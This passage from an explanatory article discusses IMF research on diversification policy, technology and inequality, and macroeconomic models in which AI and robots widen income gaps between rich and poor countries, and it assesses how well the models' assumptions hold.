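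| Vietnam, 1986–2015 | Freer trade and private business, education, support for chosen industries | A shift from farming to industry, with little help from the support for chosen industries |

The results for Vietnam come from the paper's case study. The paper's summary table instead lists only limited diversification of goods exports for Vietnam. The wording is identical to Georgia's entry, so this is probably a copying error.

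Deléchat and colleagues concluded that broad-based policies and economic stability come first, and that diversification often takes two or three decades. They wrote that industrial policy can help, "but the bar to get such policies right is high". They preferred "soft" measures, such as training workers for a particular industry or removing the regulations that hold it back, to "hard" ones such as subsidies and tax exemptions, which are expensive and difficult to withdraw.

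The six cases cannot establish this ranking. The authors acknowledged that they lacked the data and methods to measure each policy's effect. All six governments combined broad-based and industrial policies, so nobody can tell what either would have achieved alone. Costa Rica and India, two of the more successful cases, both used the kind of tax exemption that the authors warned against. The evidence that exemptions are costly is firmer, because Gabon and Senegal clearly lost revenue from them, whatever they gained in return.

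Governments have adopted industrial policies without waiting for better evidence. In a survey of 58 IMF country teams, 62 percent reported that their country had introduced some form of industrial policy in the previous five years. Fewer than half of the teams had discussed such policies with the government in the previous two years.

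## How he and his co-authors came to study AI and poor countries

In 2018, when Papageorgiou and his co-authors asked why the route through manufacturing was closing, they left automation out of their main explanation. Two years later, he and four others wrote a paper about it, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020). They said they wrote it because economists had studied the effects of AI almost entirely in rich countries. They did not explain how the five of them came to work together, so that part of the story is inferred from earlier papers, acknowledgements and funding records.

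### Technology and inequality

Papageorgiou had worked on the effects of new technology since his first years at the IMF. *Globalization and inequality* (Lall, Jaumotte and colleagues 2007), a *World Economic Outlook* chapter of which he was a main author, examined why income gaps within most countries had widened over two decades. *Technology Widening Rich-Poor Gap* (Jaumotte 2007), a summary for general readers, reported that technology alone, rather than trade as many people believed, explained most of the increase since the early 1980s, because it raised the demand for skill and replaced less skilled workers.

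Papageorgiou, Lall and Jaumotte turned the chapter into a working paper, *Rising Income Inequality* (2008), and a journal published the final version in 2013. It covers 51 countries from 1981 to 2003. It measures technology by the share of computers and communications equipment in a country's capital stock, and inequality by the Gini coefficient, which rises as incomes become less equal. A typical increase in the technology measure (one standard deviation) raised the Gini by 2.9 percent. Foreign direct investment raised it by as much, but higher exports and lower tariffs reduced inequality, so the effects of globalisation largely cancelled out.

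The result for technology is less firm than the headline suggests, because it is significant only at the 10 percent level in the authors' preferred version. They also acknowledged that trade may lead firms to buy computers, so some of the effect they credited to technology may be due to trade.

Like the AI paper, this research treats computers as a special kind of capital that can replace less skilled workers, but it compares people within countries rather than comparing countries. The AI paper cites none of Papageorgiou's earlier work, including this research. The inequality research shows his long-standing interest in the subject, but the AI paper's model came from elsewhere.

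### The robot model

The model came from Andrew Berg and Felipe Zanna of the IMF and Edward Buffie of Indiana University. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2017), they studied a single rich economy with two kinds of capital. Traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, makes workers more productive. "Robots" (AI, computers and networks as well as actual robots) compete with workers for the same tasks. Robots also make traditional capital more productive, so investment in one encourages investment in the other.

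In their simulations, better robots raised income per person by 30 to 240 percent in the long run. Wages fell at first and in many cases took 20 to 50 years or more to recover. When robots replaced only unskilled workers, unskilled wages ended 26 to 56 percent lower while skilled wages rose by 56 to 157 percent.

Papageorgiou was not an author, but Berg, Buffie and Zanna thanked him in the December 2017 draft. In the published article (2018), they also cited a 2008 paper by Papageorgiou and Marianne Saam on production functions that nest one CES function inside another, which is how the robot model combines its inputs. He therefore knew about the project by late 2017, and it used a technique he specialized in. He and Berg had also written together since 2010, on how the global financial crisis affected low-income countries.

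Meanwhile, economists in the IMF's African Department were extending the idea to poor countries. In *The Future of Work in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Abdychev, Alonso and colleagues (2018) studied how the region could create the 20 million jobs a year its growing population would need. The team of ten included Cristian Alonso, Siddharth Kothari and Sidra Rehman, but neither Berg nor Papageorgiou. They built a model of two regions, one rich and one poor, which Alonso and colleagues later described as an early version of their own model.

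The DFID–IMF programme is the most likely reason he became involved. According to the IMF's *Macro Research for Development*, Britain launched the programme in March 2012, and the programme's money expanded the work of the Development Macroeconomics Division, which Papageorgiou led from 2018. The 2020 paper acknowledges DFID's funding, and the British government's website lists the work of Alonso and colleagues under the programme. A paper on AI and poor countries suited both the division and its funder. It is unknown whether Papageorgiou proposed the paper or whether Berg or the African Department economists brought it to him.

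### Two countries with the same robots

In the basic model, a rich and a poor country can both buy the same robots. They differ only in TFP, which Alonso and colleagues set so that the rich country's output per person is 15 times the poor country's. This is roughly the gap between the United States and low-income countries. Each country produces according to the formula

Y = A K^a V^(1−a)

where V = [e^(1/s) L^((s−1)/s) + (1−e)^(1/s) (bZ)^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

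Y is output, A is TFP, K is traditional capital and L is labour. Z is the number of robots and b is their productivity. V is the work done by people and robots together. e sets the weight of people in V, and s is the elasticity of substitution between people and robots. Capital's share of income, a, is 0.35. Robots initially earn 4 percent of income in the rich country.

Firms buy more robots where wages are high, because each robot saves them more. In the model, the ratio of robots per worker between the rich and poor countries equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power of the elasticity. Wages in the rich country are about 14 times as high, so it has about 200 times as many robots per worker if the elasticity is 2, and about 2,800 times as many if it is 3.

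The "AI revolution" is a doubling of b in both countries. The table shows the long-run effect, calculated from the model's equations. Its figure for the rich country at an elasticity of 3 matches the 39 percent that Alonso and colleagues report.

| Elasticity (s) | Robots' initial share of income, poor country | Rise in GDP, rich country | Rise in GDP, poor country | Income gap (15 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
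| 1 | 4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 17.0 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 39% | 0.1% | 20.8 |

With an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, both countries gain equally. With an elasticity of 3, the poor country gains almost nothing, because better robots are of little use to an economy that has hardly any. The rich country moves ahead, so the gap widens. Inequality also rises within the rich country, where wages grow by about 12 percent but labour's share of income drops from 61 to 49 percent.

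### Capital flows and a temporary fall in output

The poor country can do worse than this during the transition to the long run. When robots improve, investing in them and in the traditional capital that works with them becomes much more profitable in the rich country. If money can cross borders, savers in the poor country lend abroad. Economists call this an "uphill" flow, since one might expect capital to move from rich to poor countries. With an elasticity of 3, the poor country's stock of traditional capital shrinks for a long time and its GDP falls. Wages fall in both countries at first, but further and for longer in the poor one.

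These loans later pay interest, so people in the poor country can eventually consume more than the country produces. A government that blocked the outflow would avoid most of the fall in GDP but lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. Alonso and colleagues accepted that better robots leave both countries better off overall in this model, but they warned about the gap between countries and the years of transition. Ownership of the foreign assets also matters. The model has one household per country, whereas in a real poor country a small minority would probably receive most of the interest while workers bore the lower wages.

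### Robots that replace only unskilled workers

Alonso and colleagues then divided workers into skilled and unskilled and let robots replace only the unskilled. They counted workers with more than secondary education as skilled, which made up 30 percent of workers in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one. This difference explains part of the income gap, so the poor country's TFP can be about 38 percent of the rich country's instead of 19 percent. Countries still diverge, but less than before. With an elasticity of 3, the rich country's GDP rises by 23 percent instead of 39, because robots replace fewer people and the supply of skilled workers to work with them is limited.

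A final version adds trade in two goods, and the poor country makes only the one that needs more unskilled labour. Better robots lower unskilled wages and therefore the price of that good, so the poor country's exports buy fewer imports and investment there becomes less attractive. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the country's GDP falls permanently. This is the paper's most alarming result, and it requires the most assumptions.

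Alonso and colleagues expected Africa to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030. Many policymakers had hoped that young Africans would take over factory work from China as Chinese wages rose, but the authors warned that robots "may steal these jobs from Africa" unless productivity and education improved quickly.

The model leaves out one reason for that fear. Many economists value factories because workers and firms learn there and become more productive. In the model no industry has this advantage, so losing factories does no special harm. The paper may therefore understate the danger.

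### How well the assumptions hold

Whether poor countries fall behind depends on how easily robots replace labour. Abdychev and colleagues had shown that if robots mainly help workers do their jobs, cheap labour makes robots more profitable in Africa, and the poor region catches up.

To support an elasticity between 1.5 and 3, Alonso and colleagues compared wages with the number of industrial robots per manufacturing worker in 43 countries in 2010. Where wages were 1 percent higher, robots per worker were about 1.65 percent higher. They also compared changes over time and found a slope of about 3, but only after leaving out Greece, Iran and Argentina. With those countries included, the slope was barely above 1, the value at which the divergence disappears. Rich countries may also have more robots for reasons other than wages, such as large car industries. Alonso and colleagues said a rigorous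 estimate was beyond the scope of the paper. Industrial robots are also a poor guide to software that writes or analyses.

American data give better support. Alonso and colleagues cited estimates that the elasticity of substitution between labour and information technology rose from 2.5 to 3.3 after the late 1990s. But these estimates cover only one rich country, and Papageorgiou's early research with John Duffy had suggested that capital replaces labour less easily in the poorest countries.

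Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, casts more doubt on the idea that machines mainly replace unskilled workers. According to a World Bank press release reprinted in Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the share of jobs that generative AI might automate is over three times as large in rich countries as in poor and middle-income ones. Alonso and colleagues had noted in 2020 that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price effect would reverse and the goods that poor countries sell would become more expensive. The permanent fall in GDP therefore looks less likely with generative AI. The basic divergence could still occur, because firms save the most by replacing workers where wages are highest.

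The other important assumption is that both countries get the same technology at the same time. Incomes diverge anyway in the model, so worse access for poor countries would normally widen the gap further. Their access is probably worse in practice. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used data on actual AI use and found limited signs that it was spreading beyond a small professional group in developing economies. Countries without English as an official language faced an additional barrier. However, Alonso and colleagues acknowledged that new technology might let poor countries skip costly stages of development, as mobile phones have let them do without landlines. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) takes a similarly hopeful view, provided that countries adapt AI to local languages and institutions.

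The results also depend on the size of the improvement, and the authors chose a doubling largely for convenience. By the same equations, with an elasticity of 3, the rich country could grow without limit if robot productivity rose slightly more than fourfold. The poor country would need a rise of about 55-fold. Under its assumptions, the model is a good guide to the direction of the effect but a poor basis for forecasting its size.

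### Policies to raise wages

Papageorgiou's second AI paper, *Searching for Wage Growth* (Berg, Buffie and colleagues, 2024), is about what governments can do. He wrote it with Mariarosaria Comunale, also of the IMF, and the three economists who developed the original robot model. The paper compares three policies in an economy modelled on the United States: cutting corporate tax, building infrastructure and spending more on education. In each case the government pays for the policy by reducing transfers to capitalists and skilled workers. In the model, the poorest 40 percent of households are unskilled workers who spend everything they earn.

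In an economy without robots, a corporate tax cut encourages investment, and wages rise by the same percentage for everyone. With robots, much of the new investment goes into machines that compete with unskilled workers, whose wages rise very little or even fall. Infrastructure also attracts private investment, but it raises unskilled wages substantially in every simulation. It does better than the tax cut under all the assumptions the authors tried.

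When robots are common, education has the additional advantage of turning people who compete with robots into people who work with them, and it makes the remaining unskilled workers scarcer. But its direct return is only 7 percent, compared with 10 percent for infrastructure, and the benefits arrive slowly. So education ranks last if the government values the future and the poor exactly as private savers do, but first if the government gives even a small extra weight to the incomes of the poor or discounts future benefits at about 4.5 percent a year instead of 6.

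The paper also tested the central assumption of the AI research. Using American data on computers and communications equipment, the authors estimated that the elasticity of substitution between robots and unskilled labour is above 2, higher than the other elasticities in their model. They admitted that such equipment is a poor proxy for robots, and noted early evidence that generative AI helps less skilled workers most.

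The journal version, *Searching for Wage Growth* (Berg, Buffie and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *Review of Economic Dynamics*. It covers a rich economy, so it cannot show whether the same ranking would hold in a poor country. The 2020 paper had also recommended education, along with higher TFP, but did not compare the costs of different policies.

### Later IMF research by other economists

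Other IMF economists have since continued the research on AI and income gaps. One of them, Giovanni Melina, had worked with Papageorgiou on the survey of the DFID–IMF programme in *Macroeconomic Research in Low-income Countries* (Ahir, Garbers and colleagues, 2021) and on the 2024 paper about diversification.

Melina and six co-authors also expected AI to widen the gap between countries, but for different reasons. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI raises TFP directly, by an amount that depends on how many jobs AI can affect, how well prepared a country is, and whether it can obtain the technology. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. In their optimistic scenario, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4 percent over ten years and American GDP by 5.6 percent.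 The gains in advanced economies could be more than double those in low-income countries, and if poor countries have limited access, the American gain is more than three times theirs. Better preparation only partly closes the gap.

In this model poor countries gain less because they have fewer office jobs, weaker institutions and less access to technology, whereas in the 2020 model the reason is that wages there are low. Better internet connections and training would help under the first explanation, but under the second, firms would still have little reason to buy robots until wages rose.

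*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) is closer to the 2020 paper. In its model, rich Asian economies adopt AI first, while poorer ones adopt it later and face higher costs of capital in the meantime. Che, Xin and Yoshida describe the resulting divergence as temporary but possibly long-lasting.

Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, put less weight on access and more on a country's capacity to use new knowledge. They estimated that a country in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years on average to leave it if its people have little education and skill, and about 25 years if their education and skill are above a certain threshold. AI could widen the gap if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, or narrow it if it makes learning cheaper where skills are scarce. The estimates are based on the past, so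 they cannot show which will happen.

### Whose views the papers express

The 2020 and 2024 papers both carry the IMF's standard notice that they express their authors' views and not necessarily those of the Fund, its Executive Board or its management. Papageorgiou was one of the officials who authorised their release, but this did not make their conclusions IMF policy.

Readers also cannot tell which ideas were his, because each paper lists its five authors alphabetically, without specifying who did what. Three of the 2020 paper's five authors presented it to a wider public in a post on the IMF's blog, *How artificial intelligence could widen the gap between rich and poor nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020). They stressed that the results "critically depend" on robots replacing workers. The World Economic Forum also published the text, as *Could artificial intelligence widen the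 gap between rich and poor nations?*

The IMF's blog page for Papageorgiou lists three posts, published between 2014 and 2019, and none is about AI.
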